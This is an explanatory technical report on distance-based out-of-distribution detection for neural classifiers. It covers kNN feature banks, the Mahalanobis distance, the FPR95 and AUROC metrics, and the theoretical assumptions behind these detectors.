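# Distance-based out-of-distribution detection in neural classifiers, and when stored training features fail to reveal unfamiliar inputs

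## What a distance-based detector does and how its success is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the training data. It matters especially for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs will label even a photograph of an airplane as one or the other, and may do so with high confidence. Researchers call inputs from the training distribution in-distribution (ID) and all other inputs out-of-distribution (OOD). Most often, an OOD input shows a class that was absent from the training data. A distance-based detector stores the values the classifier computed for its training examples, and flags a new input when its values are far from the stored ones.

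A 2019 competition in diagnosing skin lesions shows why it matters whether a classifier recognises unfamiliar inputs. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers supplied 25,331 training images covering eight diagnoses, then tested the entries on 8,238 images, some of which showed other conditions. Entrants could put an image in a ninth category, "not trained", but the organisers supplied no examples of it. The algorithms beat a group of 18 dermatologists on most of the eight diagnoses. But on images of the other conditions, the dermatologists were right 26% of the time and the algorithms 6%. The 25 best algorithms labelled 47.1% of those images as malignant, which in a clinic would lead to many needless biopsies.

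*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term "OOD detection" to 2017. Open-set recognition is essentially the same problem under another name. The related task of anomaly detection does not divide the normal data into classes. An OOD detector usually works alongside a classifier and must not reduce the classifier's accuracy on the known classes.

### Features, the feature bank and the distance score

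A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Most distance-based detectors use the output of the penultimate layer, which is the input to the last layer, as their features. ResNet-18, a common small image network, computes 512 features per image, so each image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. Because the last layer has to separate the classes using only these coordinates, training tends to gather images of the same class in the same region.

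Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the general scheme in a form that covers most detectors of this type. Let f(x) be the features of an input x. The builder runs all n training examples through the finished network and stores the results:

Z = {f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ)}

This set is the feature bank. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18 represents each one with 512 numbers, so the bank holds 25.6 million numbers. The detector is called a post-hoc method because anyone with a trained classifier and its training data can add one without changing the network.

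When a new input arrives, the detector computes its features and measures how far they lie from the bank:

D(x) = dissimilarity(Z, f(x))

Detectors differ mainly in how they define D(x). It can be the distance to the k-th nearest stored entry (the kNN distance), or the distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by how much the training features vary in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). The detector accepts the input as familiar if D(x) is at most a threshold λ and flags it otherwise. The surrounding system can then withhold the classifier's answer or pass the case to a person. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) set λ using only ID data, typically so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

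The sign of the score varies between papers. Sun and colleagues use the negative of the distance, so a higher score means a more familiar input. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines a score that rises with unfamiliarity. From here on, a larger distance means a less familiar input.

### The assumption behind the distance

The scheme works only if the features of OOD inputs lie farther from the bank than those of ID inputs. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) still describes this as the core assumption of distance-based methods. The features of a new cat photograph won't exactly match those of a stored one, so ID inputs also lie at a range of distances from the bank, and OOD inputs have to lie beyond that range. If the two ranges overlap, any threshold will misclassify some inputs.

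Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards features only for separating the known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained to distinguish cars from trucks. Its training doesn't require features that would set a dog apart from both, so a dog that happens to match the features typical of trucks lands among the trucks. They conclude that a feature distance measures whether an input produces unusual features, which is a different question from whether it came from another distribution. The objection is logically sound, but its practical importance depends on how often the two questions have different answers, which varies with the network and the OOD inputs. Li and colleagues also find that pre-training on many classes generally helps.

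The other main family of detectors uses the logits instead of the features. The simplest method takes the maximum softmax probability and treats a low value as a sign of an OOD input. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that this value tends to be lower for OOD inputs, but also that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Softmax is limited because it depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and −3. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score, which also depends on the logits' overall level. At its usual setting, it is E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)), where fᵢ(x) is the logit of class i, and a higher energy means a less familiar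 input. In the paper's example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image from SVHN, a set of house numbers, top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. But logits are a compressed version of the features (512 numbers become 10 in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18), and *CORE* (2026) points out that they retain only the part of the features that affects the class scores. All logit-based scores miss an OOD image with confident logits, whereas a distance between features may still detect it. However, in the *CORE* benchmarks, feature-based detectors showed the largest performance gap between convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs of image network, and logit-based detectors were the most consistent.

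### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An input can be unfamiliar because of what it shows or how it looks. Under semantic shift, some inputs come from classes that the training data lacked, so the distribution of labels P(Y) changes. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, for instance through different lighting, style or image quality, so the distribution of inputs P(X) changes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the difference with driving. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that never learned that class, while night-time is a covariate shift, since the objects may all be familiar even though the system is likely to recognise them less well.

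OOD detection usually means detecting semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues say that a blurry dog is still a dog, and they count covariate-shifted images of known classes as ID. A distance score can't separate the two kinds of shift, because it is a single number that either can raise. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that existing detectors relied mostly on covariate shift, though they were intended to detect semantic shift. They did well when the unfamiliar images also looked different from the training data, but performance dropped sharply when the OOD images looked similar to it and the ID images included altered versions of known classes.

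Researchers distinguish near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, from far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from it. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near-OOD datasets have only a semantic shift, while far-OOD datasets also have an obvious covariate shift. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, photographs of bottles or apples are near-OOD, and handwritten digits or close-ups of textures are far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs tend to stay close to the stored training features in feature space, so they are a harder test of the distance assumption.

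Papers can disagree about whether a dataset is near-OOD or far-OOD. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort OOD datasets into near and far by meaning, so they grouped them by how difficult they were to detect. They list iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, as far-OOD. The 2025 paper on feature bank enhancement lists it as near-OOD and cites OpenOOD for the label. A claim that a detector "handles near-OOD" therefore means little unless the reader knows which datasets it was tested on.

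### FPR95 and AUROC, worked by hand

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If OOD inputs are rare, a detector that accepts everything is nearly always right. Researchers report two other numbers, and ten made-up distances are enough to compute both. Suppose a detector gives these values to five new ID inputs and five OOD inputs:

| Input type | Distances |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 |
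| OOD | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 |

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With five ID inputs, 95% is 4.75, so the detector must accept all five, and the smallest threshold that does this is 0.8. At that threshold, it also accepts two of the five OOD inputs, those at 0.6 and 0.7, so its FPR95 is 40%. Lower is better, and a detector that guesses at random scores about 95% because it accepts OOD inputs as often as ID ones.

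AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input ranks as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. The example has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The OOD inputs at 0.6 and 0.7 each lie farther out than four of the ID inputs, and the other three lie farther out than all five. That gives 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 23 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUROC is 23/25 = 0.92. A tied pair would count as half, as *In or Out?* (2023) states. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. For a distance-based detector, AUROC therefore directly measures how often the distance assumption holds.

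FPR95 depends more heavily than AUROC on the least typical ID inputs, because they determine where the threshold falls. If the ID input at 0.8 moves to 1.2, the threshold must rise to keep accepting it. Four of the five OOD inputs are then accepted too, so FPR95 doubles to 80%, while AUROC falls only from 0.92 to 0.84.

FPR95 and AUROC also diverge for real detectors. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six OOD datasets and found that replacing the maximum softmax probability with the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%, but raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. On SVHN, the energy score improved FPR95 from 48.49% to 35.59% but worsened AUROC from 0.919 to 0.910.

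A detector can have a seemingly high AUROC and still miss many OOD inputs. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) tested ODIN, a logit-based detector, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its AUROC against SVHN was 0.899, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 50.92% of SVHN images. AUROC also doesn't measure the size of the gap between the two groups. If every ID input had a distance of 0.50 and every OOD input 0.51, AUROC would be a perfect 1, though a small error in placing the threshold would make the detector useless.

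Researchers use the name FPR95 for two different quantities. The definition above, which this report uses from here on, treats ID inputs as the positives, as *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) did when it introduced ODIN. Other researchers treat OOD inputs as the positives. They set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and measure the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. In the ten-score example, this means catching all five OOD inputs, so the threshold moves to just below 0.6. Only the ID input at 0.8 is then wrongly flagged, and the same detector on the same data has an FPR95 of 20% instead of 40%.

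*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that studies cite one another but switch between the two versions without mentioning it. Both remain in use. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, counts false alarms, as does OpenOOD v1.5. A score of 40% on either benchmark means that the detector flagged 40% of familiar inputs. It does not directly measure how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

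## Building a feature bank and scoring by nearest neighbours

The most direct way to measure an input's distance from a feature bank is the kNN distance, which compares the input with individual stored entries. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) scored inputs by plain Euclidean distance to the nearest training example, averaged over several layers. Sun and colleagues later presented their own work as the first study of nearest-neighbour distance for OOD detection, and researchers since then have usually compared their detectors with Sun and colleagues' kNN detector.

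With ordinary training, that earlier detector gave uneven results. On a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the distance detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.697 for the maximum softmax probability. On a network trained on SVHN house numbers, it detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.821 for the maximum softmax probability. Sun and colleagues also found that the plain distance works poorly on a standard classifier, and much of their contribution lies in the choices that made it work.

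### The procedure

The builder carries out the first three steps once, after training the network, and the detector repeats the other three for every new input.

1. Run each of the n training examples through the network and take its penultimate-layer features φ(x), a vector of m numbers.
2. Divide each vector by its length: z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖. This is L2 normalisation, and it places every vector on a sphere of radius 1.
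3. Store the n normalised vectors as the feature bank.
4. Compute the normalised features z* of the new input in the same way, and measure the Euclidean distance from z* to the stored vectors.
5. Sort the distances and take the k-th smallest, r_k(z*).
6. Accept the input as familiar if r_k(z*) is at most the threshold λ, and flag it otherwise.

If each input has only two features, its normalised vector is a point on the unit circle and can be described by an angle. Suppose k = 2 and the bank holds three examples of one class, at 0°, 10° and 20°, and three of another, at 90°, 100° and 110°. The distance between two unit vectors separated by an angle θ is 2 sin(θ/2).

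A threshold can be chosen from the training examples. The examples at 10° and 100° each have their second-nearest neighbour 10° away, a distance of 0.174. For the other four, it is 20° away, a distance of 0.347. A threshold of 0.35 therefore accepts all six. This calculation has to leave each example out of its own search, as Bahri and colleagues do. Otherwise each example would count as its own nearest neighbour, all six distances would be 0.174, and a threshold based on them would be too strict for new inputs.

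| New input | Angles to the two nearest stored vectors | kNN distance | Decision at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, at 14° | 4° and 6° | 0.105 | Accept |
| Unfamiliar input, at 55° | 35° and 35° | 0.601 | Flag |
| Unseen class, at 112° | 2° and 12° | 0.209 | Accept |

The detector classifies the first two inputs correctly but not the third. Lowering the threshold doesn't fix this, since any value below 0.209 would also flag four of the six training examples.

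### Why the length of a feature vector misleads

Two feature vectors can be far apart because they point in different directions or because their lengths differ. For vectors u and v at an angle θ:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos θ

If two feature vectors have the same length L and the angle between them is θ, the distance between them is 2L sin(θ/2), so it grows with length even when the angle stays the same. Suppose a familiar input has features of length 20 and lies 10° from a stored vector of the same length, at a distance of 3.49. An unfamiliar input has features of length 5 and lies 40° from its nearest stored vector, also of length 5, at a distance of 3.42. The unfamiliar input differs four times as much in direction, but it looks slightly more familiar when distances are computed without normalising the features.

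Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger network, a ResNet-50 they had trained contrastively on ImageNet. Its features were longer for ImageNet images than for close-ups of textures, so distances between ID features could be large. Normalisation lowered FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points. The normalised detector averaged 38.47%, which implies about 99.5% without normalisation, worse than the 95% that guessing would give.

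The explanation doesn't hold for every network. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, report that OOD features are not generally shorter than ID features, and that the earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks trained for an unusually long time. Normalising may still help when OOD features aren't shorter, because any variation in length that is unrelated to familiarity adds noise to the distance.

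Results from a second detector suggest that normalisation also helps without contrastive training. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, transform the features with a function of the distances between them, find the main directions in which the transformed training features vary, and score an input by how badly those directions reconstruct it. On a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, normalisation reduced the average FPR95 of one version of this detector from 94.88% to 48.60%. Normalising does discard any useful information in the length of the features, which some other detectors use as a score.

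After normalisation, the formula above reduces to ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ, so ranking stored vectors by distance is the same as ranking them by angle. *OODD* (2025) points out that the detector can therefore compare cosines, each of which, for unit vectors, is a single dot product (multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results).

### Choosing the layer, the distance and k

A contrastively trained network has a small network called the projection head after its penultimate layer. The training objective applies to the head's output, but distance can be measured using either that output or the penultimate features. Sun and colleagues compared the two on their ImageNet network, where the penultimate layer computes 2,048 numbers and the head 128. The penultimate features gave a lower FPR95 on all four OOD datasets, probably because they retain more information.

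Earlier layers appear to be even worse. Fang and colleagues applied their detector to each of the four main blocks of a ResNet-50. Average FPR95 was 80.87% at the first block, 79.69% at the second, 72.38% at the third and 48.60% at the last, whose output supplies the penultimate features. They attribute this to early layers capturing fine-grained image patterns, while differences in meaning emerge in later layers.

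The builder can also replace the k-th distance with the average distance to the k nearest entries. In the circle example, this would lower the score of the input at 112° from 0.209 to 0.122 and leave the score of the input at 55° unchanged. Sun and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly on ImageNet when they tuned k separately for each, and they kept the k-th distance because it has a clearer theoretical interpretation.

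*Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo, 2019) compared the average distance to the k nearest neighbours with the distance to the k-th, using data without a neural network. On a large collection of synthetic benchmarks, the average distance failed a significance test on AUROC in 56.5% of cases and the k-th distance in 58.3%. On 23 real datasets, the difference was not statistically significant. The choice matters little for performance, but published descriptions of the score differ. *Catalyst* (2026) describes the method of Sun and colleagues as an average over k neighbours with no normalisation step, while Fang and colleagues include normalisation but use only the nearest neighbour. Results listed under "kNN" in two papers may therefore come from different scores.

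The best k depends on the size of the bank. Gu and colleagues treat the k-th distance as an estimate of the radius of the smallest ball around the input that contains a share k/n of the underlying distribution's probability, where n is the number of vectors in the bank. For the score to keep the same meaning, k must therefore grow in proportion to n. Sun and colleagues scaled k this way on ImageNet, where the best k was 1,000 for the full bank of 1,281,167 vectors and 10 for a random 1% sample, about 0.08% of the bank in each case. The best share also varies between datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, but the validation procedure selected k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100.

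If k is larger than the number of stored examples in a class, the ranking can reverse. The two classes in the circle example have three vectors each, so with k = 4 at least one neighbour must come from the other class. A new input at 10°, in the middle of a known class, then has its fourth-nearest neighbour 80° away and scores 1.286. The input at 55°, in the empty gap between the classes, scores lower, at 0.765, because its fourth-nearest neighbour is 45° away. If k is very small, a few unusual training images can make inputs near them look familiar.

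Between these extremes, performance often changes little. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues applied the detector to four networks that classify objects in radar images, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of familiar inputs. For every network, the detector flagged all 7,200 greyscale photographs of household-sized objects and all 7,200 images of random noise, whether k was 1, 10 or 100. The choice of k mattered more for a harder set of 114 radar images taken from a steeper angle. Depending on the network, the detector flagged 82% to 96% of them with k = 1 and 65% to 83% with k = 100. The share fell for all four networks, though Rainey and colleagues did not consider the variation across k significant.

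Sun and colleagues compared design choices on only one network, a contrastively trained ResNet-50, but the detector's performance depends heavily on the network. In their results for ViT-B/16, a transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, kNN averages 38.0% FPR95 over four OOD datasets, against 63.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. The order is reversed in the results Fang and colleagues list for another trained copy of ViT-B/16 on OOD datasets with the same names, with 56.75% for kNN and 43.21% for Mahalanobis. The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution, but it doesn't always outperform a score that makes one.

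### Size of the bank, search time and memory

Sun and colleagues tested whether the detector needs every training example. They drew a random 1% of the ImageNet bank (about 12,800 vectors, or 13 per class) and reduced k from 1,000 to 10. The times below are the total for one image, including the network's computation.

| Training | Share of bank | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
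| Contrastive | 100% | 38.47% | 0.909 | 10.47 ms |
| Contrastive | 1% | 39.18% | 0.906 | 7.04 ms |
| Ordinary | 100% | 54.68% | 0.844 | 10.31 ms |
| Ordinary | 1% | 54.32% | 0.846 | 7.04 ms |

Discarding 99% of the bank raised average FPR95 by 0.71 points on the contrastively trained network and lowered it slightly on the other. The contrastive network's largest increase was on textures, from 15.55% to 16.97%. The OOD datasets differ clearly from ImageNet, whose classes are roughly equal in size. A class with few training images would have far fewer than 13 vectors in a 1% sample and might have none, so new examples of that class could look unfamiliar.

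Scoring an image with the 1% sample took 7.04 ms, the same as with the maximum softmax probability, which needs no search, so searching the sample added no measurable time. Searching the full bank added about 3.4 ms. An exhaustive search compares the input with every stored vector, so *CORE* gives the amount of computation as proportional to the number of vectors times their dimension. For the full ImageNet bank, that is about 2.6 billion multiplications per image.

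Memory is often the tighter limit. At four bytes per number, the full ImageNet bank takes up about 10.5 GB, the 1% sample about 105 MB and the CIFAR-10 bank from the previous section about 102 MB. In practice, Fang and colleagues measured more for the full ImageNet bank, about 20 GiB, with each search taking 15.6 ms on their machine. Their own detector needed less than 100 MiB and less than 0.5 ms because it keeps only a compressed description of the training features.

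Sun and colleagues searched with Faiss, an open-source library for finding similar vectors, using an index that checks every entry. Faiss also offers approximate indexes, which can be much faster on large collections but may miss some true neighbours. *The Faiss library* (2024) recommends choosing an index first by the size of the collection and the available memory, then by the trade-off between accuracy and build time. Given the results above, taking a random sample is a simpler first step for a bank of ImageNet's size.

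### From distance to density

The k-th distance gives an estimate of how densely the training features fill the space around an input.

The ball around z with radius r = r_k(z) just reaches the k-th nearest stored vector. It contains k of the n stored vectors, so k/n is a natural estimate of the probability that an ID input falls inside it.

The next step is to measure the size of the region. Normalised features lie on the surface of a sphere in m dimensions, and that surface has m − 1 dimensions, just as the surface of a globe has two. For a small radius r, the part of the surface inside the ball has size about c·r^(m−1), where c is a constant that depends only on m.

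Density is probability divided by size, so the estimated density of ID features at z is:

p̂(z) = k / (c·n·r^(m−1))

Only the distance r changes from one input to the next, so a larger distance always means a lower estimated density, and a threshold on distance is also a threshold on density. On the circle, m = 2, and c = 2 because a small arc extends a distance r to each side. With n = 6 and k = 2, the estimated density is about 0.80 per radian at 112° and 0.28 at 55°. The distance threshold of 0.35 corresponds to a density of 0.48.

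Sun and colleagues take the accuracy of this estimate from Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, who use k − 1 in place of k, a correction that hardly matters at k = 1,000. In d dimensions, Zhao and Lai show that the average error is at most a constant times:

(k/n)^(1/d) + k^(−1/2)

The term (k/n)^(1/d) reflects the error from averaging the density over the whole ball, since a larger ball covers places where the density differs from that at its centre. The term k^(−1/2) reflects the randomness of a count based on k examples. Taking a 1% sample and reducing k in proportion leaves k/n unchanged, so only the randomness grows. For ImageNet, k^(−1/2) rises from 0.03 to 0.32, and the small loss in the experiment suggests that the added randomness does little harm to detection.

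The bound requires the density to change gradually and to stay above some minimum wherever ID inputs occur. Zhao and Lai also analysed distributions whose density falls towards zero, and found that the estimate becomes inaccurate in the sparse tails, where the ball has to be large. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is likely to fall in these tails.

### Why high dimension hurts

The blurring term barely shrinks when d is large. With k/n at 0.08%, it is 0.0008 in one dimension and 0.49 in ten. For the 2,047-dimensional surface on which ResNet-50's normalised features lie, it is 0.997, and no realistic number of extra training images would reduce it noticeably.

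Solving the density formula for r gives a distance proportional to p̂^(−1/(m−1)). If one place has ten times the density of another, its kNN distance is ten times smaller on a circle, 21% smaller on a ten-dimensional surface and only 0.11% smaller on a 2,047-dimensional one. Detection depends only on the order of the scores, so even a difference this small would be enough if the distances were exact, but chance variation can easily exceed 0.11%.

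Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, give a geometric example. If 50,000 points are spread evenly through a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube needs sides of about 0.996 to hold ten of them, so the ten "nearest" neighbours come from almost the entire space. The paper also cites a 1999 result that, as dimension grows, the difference between the distances to the nearest and farthest random points becomes negligible compared with the distance to the nearest.

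Fang and colleagues describe in-distribution features as lying mostly in a subspace of much lower dimension, which would explain why the detector works with 2,048 features. The number of features therefore overstates the difficulty, though irrelevant features can still add noise.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this by training a network to predict each class from only its most relevant features, about a quarter of the total. On CIFAR-100, the kNN detector's average FPR95 fell from 47.21% to 31.25%. It was 42.21% with a random subset of the same size and 63.96% with the least relevant features. Most of the gain therefore came from selecting useful features rather than from using fewer. Detection was worse with 5% of the features than with a quarter, presumably because the network lost information that separates ID from OOD inputs.

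### The optimality theorem and its premise

Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, thresholding the kNN distance gives the same decisions as an optimal classifier working from estimated densities. They suppose that a share ε of incoming inputs is OOD and the rest ID. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input with features z is ID is:

P(ID | z) = (1 − ε)·p_in(z) / [(1 − ε)·p_in(z) + ε·p_out(z)]

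Here p_in and p_out are the densities of ID and OOD features. The Bayes-optimal classifier accepts an input when this probability is at least a chosen level β. The detector can estimate p_in from the feature bank, but it has no OOD examples for estimating p_out. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that OOD features are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense ID region and never appear inside it. That is, p_out(z) equals a constant c₀ where p_in(z) is below a cutoff, and zero elsewhere.

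With the estimates in place of the true densities, the theorem states that the Bayes classifier accepts exactly those inputs for which:

r_k(z) ≤ [(1 − β)(1 − ε)k / (β·ε·c·n·c₀)]^(1/(m−1))

Where the OOD density is c₀, the condition P(ID | z) ≥ β rearranges to p_in(z) ≥ β·ε·c₀ / [(1 − β)(1 − ε)]. Replacing p_in(z) with its estimate k/(c·n·r^(m−1)) and solving for r gives the formula. If half of all inputs are OOD and β is one half, the rule is to accept an input when the estimated ID density is at least c₀.

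The result is weaker than "optimal" might suggest. It concerns estimated densities, so all the errors described above affect it. To satisfy the theorem, Sun and colleagues also set the cutoff for the OOD region exactly at the detector's decision boundary, which assumes that OOD inputs occur only where the detector rejects. The theorem shows that the kNN rule is the right one if unfamiliar inputs avoid the dense ID region, but it provides no evidence that they do.

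The input at 112° in the circle example breaks this premise. The estimated ID density there is 0.80, well above the 0.48 that corresponds to the threshold, so under the theorem's assumptions p_out is zero there and the input is certainly ID. Suppose instead that the unseen class is spread evenly over an arc of half a radian (about 29°) centred on 112°, which gives it a density of 2 there. If half of all inputs come from this class, the probability that the input is ID is 0.80/(0.80 + 2), or about 28%. The kNN detector accepts the input, although a Bayes classifier that knew both densities would reject it at β = ½.

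Other guarantees for nearest-neighbour methods make similar assumptions. Bahri and colleagues define OOD inputs as points where the ID density is zero, and prove that a suitable threshold catches all of them. Gu and colleagues assume that normal and anomalous data occupy regions that do not overlap. Bahri and colleagues also prove, more generally, that with enough data the kNN distance ranks any two points correctly by ID density if their densities differ sufficiently. But an OOD input whose features fall among the training features has a high ID density, so even a perfect density estimate would rank it as familiar.

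Sun and colleagues say their uniform OOD distribution avoids strong assumptions about unknown inputs, and acknowledge that their experiments only approximate it with a finite set of datasets. The uniform distribution is least realistic for near-OOD inputs. Ghosal and colleagues tested the kNN detector on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. Its FPR95 averaged 18.50% on six far-OOD datasets and was 58.34% on CIFAR-100, which is near-OOD.

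## Replacing the bank with class means and a covariance: the Mahalanobis distance

A kNN detector stores the training examples, or a sample of them, and searches them for every new input. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance stores only the average features of each class and how much the features vary around those averages in each direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed this detector for trained neural classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, and most later versions change only one or two of its steps.

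### How the score works

The builder runs the n training examples through the network and averages the features of the n_j examples in each class j. This gives one mean per class:

μ_j = (1/n_j) · (sum of f(xᵢ) over the examples in class j)

The builder then subtracts from each example the mean of its own class and computes a single covariance matrix S from what remains. S records how much each feature varies within classes and how the features vary together. For a new input x, the detector computes a distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

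d_j(x) = (f(x) − μ_j)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_j)

D(x) = min over j of d_j(x)

Strictly, d_j is the square of the Mahalanobis distance. Detectors usually omit the square root because taking it wouldn't change how the inputs rank.

The matrix formula is easier to read along the principal directions of S, where the features are uncorrelated. If the input is offset from the class mean by aᵢ along direction i, and the training features have variance vᵢ in that direction, then d_j is the sum of aᵢ²/vᵢ over all directions. The same offset therefore adds more to d_j in directions where the training features vary less.

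Suppose a network computes two features, with a variance of 1 along one axis and 0.01 along the other. Input A lies 1 unit from the class mean along the wide axis, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1²/1 = 1. Input B lies 0.5 units from the mean along the narrow axis, so its squared distance is 0.5²/0.01 = 25. B is closer in Euclidean distance, but the Mahalanobis distance ranks it as far less familiar because it is five standard deviations from the mean, while A is one. If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of the class lies within a squared distance of about 6, so a threshold there accepts A and flags B.

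If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the log density of class j at f(x) is a constant minus d_j(x)/2, with the same constant for every class. Thresholding the smallest distance is therefore equivalent to thresholding the highest class density. Like the kNN distance, this method fails to detect an OOD input whose features fall in a dense region.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its connection with softmax. If each class is Gaussian and all classes share a covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The converse doesn't hold, since features with other distributions can also feed a softmax layer, and they claim only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they assigned test images to the class with the nearest mean and matched the softmax classifier's accuracy on three datasets. This result supports the positions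 of the class means but gives little evidence about the outer edge of each class, where the detector's threshold falls.

### What the original results depended on

Lee and colleagues added two refinements to the basic score. One changes each pixel of the input slightly to lower the distance, which tends to widen the gap between ID and OOD scores. The other computes a distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum. Both improved detection substantially on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD inputs.

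| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.53% | 0.899 |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer only | 45.49% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis with pixel changes | 7.74% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.55% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.58% | 0.991 |

However, Lee and colleagues tuned the refinements on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset they were about to test, and a builder rarely has examples of the inputs a detector will face. When they instead tuned on adversarial images, which are familiar images altered to mislead the classifier, the full method's FPR95 rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, it rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. Müller and Hein note that researchers have since moved to using only the penultimate features, which leaves nothing to tune except the threshold.

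### Storage and computation compared with a full bank

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the summary consists of 1,000 means of 2,048 numbers each and a 2,048 × 2,048 covariance matrix, or about 6.2 million numbers in total. At four bytes per number, the summary takes 25 MB, compared with 10.5 GB for the full bank and 105 MB for the 1% sample. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it takes about 1 MB, compared with 102 MB for the full bank.

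The saving in computation depends on how the builder implements the formula. Evaluating it separately for each of the 1,000 classes takes about 4.2 billion multiplications per image, more than an exhaustive search of the full bank. But the builder can multiply the class means by S^(−1/2) in advance, and the detector can multiply each new feature vector by the same matrix. The Mahalanobis distance is then the ordinary Euclidean distance between the transformed vectors. Transforming one input takes about 4.2 million multiplications and comparing it with the means takes another 2 million, in total roughly 420 times fewer than an exhaustive search.

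Storing class means and a shared covariance also makes it easy to add a class. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's mean and mix its covariance into the shared one, without retraining the network.

Compressing the bank into class means and a covariance discards the shape of each class. If a class contains two distinct kinds of image, its mean may fall in the empty space between their features. An unfamiliar input whose features match that mean would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero, but a kNN detector could still find that no training example is nearby.

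### How many examples the covariance needs

A separate covariance matrix for each class would describe the classes more accurately, but a class rarely has enough examples to estimate one. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix of 512 features estimated from 500 examples can't be inverted, because the examples have no variance in some directions. Pooling the 100 classes gives 50,000 examples for a single matrix.

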